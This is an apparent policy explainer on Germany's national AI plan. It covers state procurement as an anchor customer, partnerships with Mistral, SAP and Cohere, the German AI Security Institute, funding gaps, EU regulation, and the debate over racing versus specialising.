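The government also wants to help AI suppliers by becoming an anchor customer, a large, reliable buyer whose orders give suppliers enough certainty to invest. Suppose a German company needs 40 million euros for a data centre. A bank may refuse to lend the money if the company only hopes to find customers, but would be more willing if a ministry had promised to rent half the capacity for five years.

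The first recommendation in the final report of the Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz was to oblige the state to act as an anchor customer. Wildberger is sympathetic and, according to Menhard, wants to invest in AI mainly for the public sector.

The best existing example is the federal AI cloud, which is meant to give authorities computing and AI services under German control. The digital ministry awarded the contract in May 2026. It is worth up to 250 million euros, according to *KI-Cloud und GovTech* (Cornelißen, 2026). That figure is a maximum, and a supplier can borrow more easily against a guaranteed order. Even the full amount is only 5% to 8% of the cost of a gigafactory.

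Others want the state to spend far more. T-Systems, the IT services arm of Deutsche Telekom, has published recommendations that at least 10% of defence spending go to AI and other disruptive technologies. That would be about 15 billion euros a year by 2029, based on the paper's forecast of a 152 billion euro defence budget. T-Systems would benefit, since it sells computing services to public authorities. The general point about pooling orders is still sound, because one large contract gives a supplier more security than a thousand small ones with different requirements.

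Pooling orders is difficult in practice. GovTech Deutschland, an association for public-sector technology, has its own cloud contract, also worth up to 250 million euros. Cornelißen compared the procurement records and found that the two contracts have different buyers and winners. Municipal IT providers accuse the association of building a separate set of platforms alongside the official bodies. Markus Richter, the state secretary who led the task force, also chairs the association's presiding committee. The government says federal employees take no part in contract decisions at GovTech's platform company.

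Procurement law limits the idea too. EU rules generally require authorities to put large contracts out to tender, so a ministry can't choose a supplier just because it is German. It can set conditions that a sovereign supplier would find easier to meet, such as storage in Europe and an easy way to leave the contract. In October, Hesse (2026) reported in *Bundesregierung* that the government had decided against one such condition, which would have required suppliers of software to the state to disclose which code AI wrote.

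### Four tracks for AI models

The ministries want more independence from American AI companies but, in the Zentrum's reading, doubt that Europe can replace those companies' models soon. They therefore plan to pursue four approaches at once.

| Track | What Germany would get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the world's best models | The most capable AI now | Depends on foreign companies and governments |
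| European fallback models | Something to use if access ends | Few firm contracts |
| Specialised industrial models | Products based on German data and skills | Companies have to share data |
| New model and chip designs | A chance to overtake the leaders | Nobody can predict success |

#### Access to the best models

The report calls this access "sovereign", but the Zentrum says the government is still counting on American suppliers and has mostly changed how it describes them. Some arrangements can make such access somewhat safer. In September 2025, for example, SAP and OpenAI announced a service for German public authorities that would run OpenAI's models on Microsoft technology in data centres operated by an SAP subsidiary.

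This can keep a town hall's files in Germany and put German staff in charge of the machines. It wouldn't necessarily protect the town hall from an American order like the one in June, because OpenAI would still own the model and supply the updates. A contract that lets the German operator keep running the last version after a cut-off would be an improvement, but the US government might not allow American companies to sign one.

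#### European fallback models

The fallback models are to come from European companies working with "Wertepartner", countries that share Germany's values. France and Canada are the most obvious partners.

In November 2025 the German government signed a letter of intent with Mistral and SAP, Germany's largest software company, to bring European AI into public administration. France was also involved. They planned to follow the letter with a binding framework agreement by mid-2026.

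That agreement hasn't come. Gerke's *Rahmenvertrag vom Tisch* reported that Germany had pulled out of the project. On 14 October 2026, heise online's *Digitalministerium stellt klar* (2026) reported that the digital ministry denied this and said the cooperation was continuing unchanged. On 3 December, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Keine Verpflichtung bei KI-Partnerschaft von Mistral und SAP* (2026) published the government's answer to a parliamentary inquiry, which confirmed that there is no binding agreement, only the letter of intent to explore closer cooperation.

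The ministry's denial and the government's answer can both be true, because Germany never signed a contract that it could leave, and talks can continue for years. But Mistral can't hire engineers or order chips based on a letter of intent. More than a year after the letter, the best-known project for a European alternative still has no guaranteed customer, which the anchor customer policy is supposed to provide.

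In an unusual form of partnership with Canada, the government is buying a stake in Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, for one euro. This may only be a first step, according to the dpa story *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation*. One euro won't help Cohere pay to train its next model, but the stake comes with special rights, which matter much more than its size. If they included a veto over a sale, for instance, Germany could stop an unfriendly buyer from taking over a company whose models its authorities use.

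Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was in Berlin during the summit. The talks focused on AI sovereignty and closer cooperation with Canada's European partners, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada's international AI partnerships* (2026). But Cohere is a Canadian company, so it isn't clear that it would count towards the task force's target of three European frontier labs.

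#### Industrial models

For the third track, Germany would develop specialised models in fields where its companies have data and knowledge that others lack. Grams is critical of most of the plan but thinks this idea is good. Independent researchers express a similar view in Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026), *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*, a set of expert comments for the Science Media Center. They think Europe's best chance of catching up is in specific applications.

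A model that only has to predict when a pump will fail can be much smaller and cheaper than a frontier model. A German pump maker can also sell it to customers it already knows. But developers often build specialised models by training a general one further on data from one field. If that general model is American or Chinese, the German product still depends on a foreign one.

#### New designs

The fourth track pays for research into different kinds of models and chips. German researchers have succeeded at this kind of work before. Björn Ommer, one of the experts who commented for the Science Media Center, led the Munich group behind latent diffusion, a method that let people generate images on an ordinary graphics card. It became the basis of Stable Diffusion, one of the most widely used image generators.

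A British company, Stability AI, was the first to build a big business on this breakthrough in image models. Some of the researchers behind it later founded Black Forest Labs in Freiburg, which gave Germany a leading company in the field. Research funding can produce another breakthrough, but the government also needs to make sure that its inventors can find money and computing power in Germany.

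### The AI security institute

The German AI Security Institute (DE-AISI) is the most concrete of the new institutions. Such institutes test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a power company's computers, and advise the government on what they find. The task force's report commits all the ministries to expanding DE-AISI.

Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security* reports that the newly established German institute will work with its French counterpart, INESIA. The two governments signed the deal at a meeting of the Franco-German Council of Ministers.

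The Zentrum worries that the institute could end up as just a name for a few existing posts at the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). The concern is reasonable, because testing frontier models takes plenty of computing power and specialists whom AI companies also want to hire. Britain initially gave 100 million pounds to the body that became its AI Security Institute. Hesse put German funding for safe AI at 250 million euros, based on the government's answers to parliament, but that money isn't necessarily new or meant for the institute.

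The institute also needs access to models before their release. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission's AI Office the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so a German institute would mostly depend on companies' goodwill or on cooperation with Brussels.

### Is any of it new?

The Zentrum's main criticism is that the ministries have relabelled existing plans. It says several of the measures were already in earlier coalition agreements and digital strategies and now appear under the heading of AI.

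The dates support this. The data centre strategy is from March, the 10% target from May and the decision on the security institute from June, while the Plattform Industrie 4.0 is more than a decade old. The newer parts are mostly targets and procedures: the role in three frontier labs, the two-and-a-half-year limit for data centres, the four-track approach and the quarterly meetings of state secretaries.

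The ministries can reply that the Chancellery had first asked for an inventory of current measures, as Unternehmen-Heute reported, so the result would be expected to include existing ones. Coordination can also be useful in itself. A joint plan could, for example, prevent one ministry from signing a five-year contract for an American language model while another pays for a German one.

But this defence doesn't fit the warning very well. The ministries say that Germany is falling behind with its present policies and has at most eighteen months to set a new course, so a better-organised list of those policies is a weak answer.

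### Where is the money?

The trade journal ZfK called the plan "18 measures without a price tag". According to Grams's summary, page 10 of the report says that the targets, indicators and measures are not funding decisions and don't pre-empt the budget.

Only parliament can approve the federal budget, so the state secretaries couldn't have promised billions in their report. But they could have estimated what each measure would cost, which would have helped parliament decide.

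The report puts private investment in AI in 2025 at about $286 billion in the United States and $3.9 billion in Germany, a ratio Grams calculates as 73 to 1. Per person, the ratio is still about 18 to 1. The OECD's estimates of total AI spending for 2023 gave a ratio of only 14 to 1, because they also include what ordinary companies spend on using AI. Private investment is the better guide to who is building new AI companies. Grams also cites a Bloomberg report that China is preparing to spend about $295 billion of state money on a national network of AI data centres over five years.

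By comparison, the known German sums are small. The AI cloud, the Nvidia deal and the funding for safe AI total about 800 million euros, assuming that the Nvidia deal costs 300 million, as Beckedahl wrote, and that none of the sums overlap. All three were public before the summit. Glauner and colleagues consider the Nvidia cooperation sensible but no substitute for European hardware and software.

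The plan came late for the 2027 budget. The cabinet normally adopts its draft budget in the summer, and the task force was only beginning its work then. Parliament can still move money around before its final vote, but the 2028 budget is the first that the ministries can draft with the finished plan available.

### The missing EU laws

The Zentrum calls the near-absence of EU law by far the biggest puzzle in the report. It names three laws that could do a lot to shape how Germany uses AI:

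- The AI Act sets rules for AI systems according to their risk.
- The Digital Markets Act restricts how the largest technology companies can use their power over customers and competitors.
- The planned Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to help Europe build more data centres and reduce its dependence on foreign cloud services.

This is a serious gap because some of these laws could achieve the government's aims with little public spending. In November 2025, for example, the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the Digital Markets Act. If the Act applied to them, German customers could find it easier to switch suppliers. Companies would like to know whether the German government will support or oppose this in Brussels.

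The government deals with EU law elsewhere, for example in the implementing law for the AI Act that Wildberger defended in March. The ministries may also disagree about how far to loosen the European rules, in which case leaving those rules out of the report made it easier to finish on time. That would be understandable, but the task force was set up partly to settle such disagreements.

### What falls due before May 2028?

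The report's main targets are for 2030, so most of the fixed dates in the 12-to-18-month window come from the budget calendar and EU law.

| Date | Step | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Every quarter | State secretaries review progress | Federal ministries |
| 12 January 2027 | Cloud providers may no longer charge customers for switching | EU, under its Data Act |
| Summer 2027 | Draft of the 2028 budget | Federal cabinet |
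| Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Last applications for data centres due to open in 2030, on the government's own timetable | Companies, states and local authorities |
| Late November 2027 | Vote on the 2028 budget | Bundestag |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules begin to apply to many high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants | EU and German authorities |

The quarterly reviews could make up for some of the missing dates, since Hesse reports that the ministries can adjust the measures along the way. For the reviews to work, the ministries need something to check in 2027, such as a signed contract with Mistral, a staffing plan for the security institute or the number of data centre permits. If they only compare current figures with a target for 2030, they will nearly always conclude that there is still time.

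## Should Germany try to keep pace with the US and China at all?

The government's plan is based on the idea that Germany should stay as close as it can to the United States and China in AI. Some experts would instead let those two countries get further ahead and put German money into industrial AI. Civil society groups ask what moving this fast is meant to achieve.

According to *Bundesregierung legt neuen KI-Fahrplan vor*, the government wants Germany to become a "sovereign AI nation" and narrow the gap with the leaders by 2030. Some of the research in the plan might one day let Germany overtake them, but none of the main targets requires it. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much money and attention to give the most advanced models, and which other questions can wait.

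### The case for keeping up

According to a summary by the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, Wildberger argues that only countries that master AI will have prosperity, growth, sovereignty, democracy and the power to stand up for their own values. He concludes that Germany should speed up now so that it has the chance to take care of everything else later.

Much of German industry agrees. Bitkom's *Deutschland zum KI-Hotspot machen* (2025) estimates that generative AI alone could add 330 billion euros in value, about 7% of German economic output, if half of companies used it. But those companies could use American models, so the estimate supports the task force's adoption targets much more strongly than it supports founding frontier labs.

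Fox and colleagues argue that general-purpose AI is spreading much faster than the computer or the internet did, and that the leading countries will give it more and more work in business and government. That work needs data centres, so a country whose hospitals and tax offices rely on AI every day has good reason to want plenty of compute at home, even if it never trains a frontier model.

Hennig (2026), in *Die gefährliche Abhängigkeit von den USA*, an essay for the Berlin daily taz, complains that Europe debates the dangers of AI while the Americans extend their lead. Hennig assumes that one of the newest language models uses about a kilowatt at full load, and converts the electrical capacity of the world's AI data centres into a "population" of virtual workers:

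| Region | Virtual workers | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 35 million | 83% |
| China | 5 million | 12% |
| Europe | 2 million | 5% |

For comparison, the United States has about 100 million human office workers. The 5% figure for Europe is close to Snabe's estimate of Europe's share of AI compute. Hennig admits that the comparison is imperfect. One problem is that it counts virtual workers by where the machines are. A company in Stuttgart may have its accounts done by a model running in Virginia, in which case the German company gets the finished work even though the American operator earns the fee.

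Reiche and Wildberger also expect the leaders in AI to write the rules for it. The EU's experience with data protection suggests that a large market gives Europe some influence over rules even without the best technology. Europe had few large internet companies when it adopted the GDPR, yet Brazil modelled its own law on it, and American companies had to follow the European rules to reach about 450 million customers. That influence may be smaller in AI, because a supplier can hold back a new model from Europe, as Meta did with Llama 4.

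### "Team Yes" and "Team No"

Wildberger divided the debate into two teams. Menhard reports that his "Team No" included people who point to AI's risks or ask whether it does what its makers promise. The Zentrum describes their questions more sympathetically. It says they ask in which direction Germany should accelerate, whether it has to copy the American model whatever the consequences, whether the technology could directly endanger other goals, and whether society ought to set limits from the start.

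Few of the critics quoted after the summit are against AI as such. Jutta Horstmann speaks for the Open Source Business Alliance, an association of companies that work with open-source software. She told Menhard that it is important for society to deal with AI and for politicians to steer it. But she found the summit largely empty of content, with no positive vision of how AI could serve society. She would have liked a debate about what Germany does and doesn't want to use AI for.

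Kai Dittmann, head of policy at the Society for Civil Rights (GFF), which takes legal action to defend basic rights, thought a summit almost entirely about AI left too little room for more practical questions. He asked whether people can easily reach a public office online, whether the office protects their privacy, and whether they find reliable information.

Menhard adds that when AI speeds up a process, it also speeds up the mistakes in it. If a housing office makes applicants submit the same certificate twice, AI can help it read both copies faster, but it would be better to stop asking for the second one, which doesn't require AI.

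Wildberger's position does not entirely match his own "Team Yes". On the first day, according to dasTECHNO, he called for clear limits, human control and independent tests for AI systems that act on their own, which is in substance a "Team No" request.

The two sides disagree more about what to do first. Wildberger's "later" works for some questions, such as whether schools may use a data centre, which Germany can build in 2027 and decide in 2029. It works badly for jobs. In a dpa interview on 1 December, published by the Ostfriesen-Zeitung as *Wildberger erwartet kräftigen Wachstumsschub durch KI* (2026), he predicted strong growth from AI but said it could also make it harder for young people to start a career. He called this a task for a generation. Suppose accounting firms stop hiring trainees in 2027 because AI does the simple bookkeeping. If the government waits until 2030 to respond,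 three years of school leavers will have missed their training, and the firms will soon be short of experienced staff.

The German Trade Union Confederation (DGB) was already arguing in a 2020 paper that employers should agree on the aims of an AI system with their workforce before introducing it. The opposition Greens made similar demands in a Bundestag motion in July 2026. They want employees to have a binding say wherever AI directs work, rates performance or prepares decisions about staff. They also want the government to keep checking whether AI is shifting income from wages to the owners of capital.

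German works councils already have a say over technology that can monitor employees, so the Greens are building on an existing right. That right can delay a new system by months, but it can also keep out a system that nobody on the shop floor would trust or use.

Critics also objected to who was on stage. Dittmann said that at a state-funded event, chief executives should not be the main people explaining who benefits from AI. Leisegang found that the environment, work, education and consumer protection came up only at the margins, if at all. The government could easily have avoided this criticism by putting a few more critics on the main panels, which would not have delayed any data centres.

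### Should Germany specialise instead?

On the evening of the summit's first day, Bergt (2026) reported in taz that experts advise Germany against a race (*In diesen KI-Bereichen könnte Deutschland punkten*). A few days later, Bergt (2026) argued in a comment that Germany can safely let the leading AI nations go ahead, as long as it makes targeted investments in important areas (*Im KI-Wettrennen gibt es eine sinnvolle Abzweigung*). The comment opens with Anthropic's planned stock market debut, at an expected valuation in the trillions, a sum no German budget can compete with.

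Researchers who commented for the Science Media Center in October named specific fields in which they see opportunities for Germany, though they don't agree on everything. Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI in Deggendorf, would put less effort into training ever larger language models and more into efficient ones for uses where Germany has a real advantage. He sees the best chances in industrial AI, robotics, automation and embedded AI, because Germany has strong industrial companies, valuable data and high standards of quality, reliability and safety.

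Embedded AI runs on a chip inside the product. For example, a circular saw could use a camera to stop the blade when a hand comes too close. It would have to react within milliseconds and work in a basement without internet, so it couldn't rely on a giant model in a distant data centre. The manufacturer needs a small, dependable model and a cheap chip, and Glauner says some promising German companies make such chips.

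Björn Ommer also thinks Europe should choose carefully which areas of AI to compete in. Frontier language models take far more resources than models for other kinds of data, such as images. Developers also need resources after training, to keep the models running and to secure those that can act on their own or connect to outside systems. Ommer's own work on image generation shows how far a university group can get in a field that requires fewer resources.

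The idea has support beyond the universities. A press commentary, Mittelstand Cafe's *Nach dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026), urged Wildberger to decide where Germany can compete. It suggested compute that mid-sized companies can use and closer links between AI, mechanical engineering and robotics. The Greens also favour small industrial models, partly because they use less energy. They cite a 2025 survey by the engineering association VDMA in which 53% of companies expected industrial AI to raise their sales by between 5% and more than 30% by 2028. These are only expectations, but they show that machine builders see a market.

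Germany has debated this choice for years. A paper on EFI's website, from 2024 or earlier, discussed whether the country should enter the global race for large models or concentrate on promising applications, especially in industry. It also noted that researchers and companies work together less often on AI than in other fields, an obstacle that supporters of specialisation tend to overlook. An AI model for pumps needs both a university's methods and the manufacturer's repair records, so weak collaboration hurts industrial AI directly.

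A more basic risk of specialising is that general models keep getting better and may take over the niche. DeepL in Cologne built a successful business on machine translation, but ordinary chatbots now translate well too. A specialised German model is safest where it relies on data or machines that the big AI companies can't easily get, such as repair records from 50,000 pumps, rather than on publicly available text.

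The ATHENE roadmap's warning about robotics is a good reason for Germany to train and keep people who understand large models, but it doesn't follow that Germany must own one of the best models.

The government's plan already includes industrial models as one of its four tracks, so those who want Germany to specialise and those who want it to keep pace can agree on a good deal. They disagree about how to spend limited money. Four billion euros could pay for one gigafactory or for 4,000 industrial projects at a million euros each. The gigafactory makes more sense if companies and researchers lack compute, but Glauner says compute isn't the main problem. He considers capital, entrepreneurship and better business conditions more important, and wants insurers to have more freedom to invest in start-ups. Fox and colleagues would disagree, because they treat compute as a basic requirement.

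The best policy is probably for Germany to specialise in the AI it builds while keeping pace with the US and China in the AI it uses. It would then need access to good general models, so a European fallback is worth some money even to people who don't care about the race. Horstmann favours open-source models, which she sees as the only way to gain full control. Her members would profit from that choice, but it would let Germany start now, with models that others have already trained.

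Wildberger still hopes for more. On 30 November he said that Europe could catch up, according to *Wildberger hält europäische KI-Aufholjagd für möglich* (2026).

### What does a deadline do to the debate?

A deadline can make a slow government act faster. In 2022 Germany needed to replace Russian gas before winter, so parliament passed a law in May to speed up construction of liquefied natural gas terminals. The first one, which would have taken years under normal procedures, opened in Wilhelmshaven that December.

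The same law let some projects skip an environmental impact assessment and gave the public less time to object. Researchers at the economic institute DIW later said that too many terminals were planned. Officials had less chance to ask how many Germany needed because they were under time pressure.

The winter of 2022 was a fixed deadline, but the twelve to eighteen months for AI are an estimate, so the government has less excuse to skip scrutiny. Warning that the window is closing soon (*"Zeitfenster schließt sich bald"*) also puts critics at a disadvantage. Anyone who asks for another three months to examine a plan seems to be using up a sixth of the time left, even if the plan is bad. If the government announces a new window in 2028, whatever Wildberger's argument leaves for "later" will be postponed again.

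### Should the EU ease its digital rules?

The dispute over EU law came up on the summit's first panel, where Roberto Viola of the European Commission warned that too much regulation deters innovation. Siemens chief executive Roland Busch and Bitkom president Ralf Wintergerst were also on the panel. According to dasTECHNO, industry and the EU want fewer rules and more use of AI.

Siemens is particularly concerned about data. Busch called the EU's Data Act "toxic" for digital business models in a July 2025 newspaper interview. Bitkom asked in a 2025 paper for AI rules that favour innovation and for data protection that lets companies train and use AI everywhere. According to Menhard, Wildberger wants large-scale deregulation.

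Leisegang replies that letting AI companies train on personal data would help the market leaders and deprive ordinary people of some of their basic rights. The Greens argue that clear rules and strong rights can be an advantage for Europe, because customers need to trust AI before they use it. Horstmann warns against the American example, saying that deregulation under President Trump has already helped large AI companies avoid liability.

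"Easing the rules" means something different for each law:

| Law | What easing it would do | Who would gain | Who could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Make it easier to train AI on personal data | European developers, and large platforms that already hold such data | People whose data the companies use |
| AI Act | Reduce or delay duties for high-risk systems | Makers of systems such as software that ranks job applicants | Applicants whom the software treats unfairly |
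| Data Act | Reduce manufacturers' duty to share data from connected products | Machine makers | Their customers and independent repair firms |

Both sides have evidence on the GDPR. The delays EFI described to German research models support Bitkom. But in May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. Leisegang is right that the freedom to use personal data is most valuable to the companies that hold the most data, since a German start-up has no social network to take data from.

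The AI Act is a poor explanation for Germany's present gap. Its rules for many high-risk systems only start to apply in December 2027. Companies may hesitate to invest before then because they don't know what the rules will require, but American and Chinese companies must follow the same rules when they sell in Europe.

Many smaller companies seem to need clarity more than deregulation. The DIHK, the umbrella organisation of Germany's chambers of commerce, says in a position paper that legal uncertainty about how data protection rules and the Data Act interact keeps companies from using data, and that paperwork overwhelms them. For example, a metal press may record each fault with the operator's name. The Data Act can give the factory's owner a right to the press's data, but the GDPR limits what anyone may do with the name. A guideline on how to remove the names could solve this within months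 without weakening anybody's rights.

The Greens have a similar proposal, which would require authorities to approve test environments within four weeks. Companies can use these environments to try out new technology under supervision. Faster decisions under the existing rules would help a start-up as much as some exemptions would.

The EU has already changed the AI Act once because of a deadline. The high-risk rules were originally due in August 2026. In November 2025, with important technical standards still missing, the Commission proposed a delay. The EU agreed on it within months, whereas the AI Act itself had taken more than three years. The delay spared companies from following rules without knowing how. But the Commission had presented its package of digital reforms without a full impact assessment, and 127 civil society groups and trade unions had protested against the planned cuts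 to digital rights.

In the next round, Germany could separate urgent changes from the rest. Guidelines and faster approvals can take effect before May 2028. A deeper change to the GDPR would affect every EU resident for many years, and the task force's eighteen months are a bad reason to hurry it.

### Would a race make AI less safe?

A developer who fears falling behind has a reason to test less. German critics of the summit mostly raised this concern indirectly. Horstmann, for example, wanted a debate about how to protect democracy, security and data from AI's harmful effects.

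In *Das Hauptproblem ist die Verantwortungslosigkeit* (Bergt 2026), a September interview for taz, AI researcher Theresa Züger argued that technology bosses who talk about the end of humanity are trying to shift responsibility away from themselves. She would rather see AI that serves the common good. She may be right about some executives, but a company can exaggerate its warnings, or use them as advertising, and still be building something dangerous.

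Germany's efforts would push the new European labs to test less, but would hardly affect testing at American labs, because those labs are worried about one another. If a European lab starts in mid-2028 and has to show a competitive model by mid-2030, three months of safety tests take up an eighth of its time. Public authorities could feel the pressure too, and an agency that must have an AI application running by 2030 may accept the first one that seems to work.

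Supporters of the plan can reply that a country without AI expertise can't test other people's models either, and that Germany now has an institute to test them. The institute would help most if it could delay a launch, or at least publish its doubts, when a model fails its tests. Wildberger's call for independent tests is a step toward that.

Specialised models are usually easier to check than general ones. An engineer can compare a model's predictions of pump failures with the pumps that later broke down. No test that simple exists for a general model that can write software, send emails and act on its own for hours.
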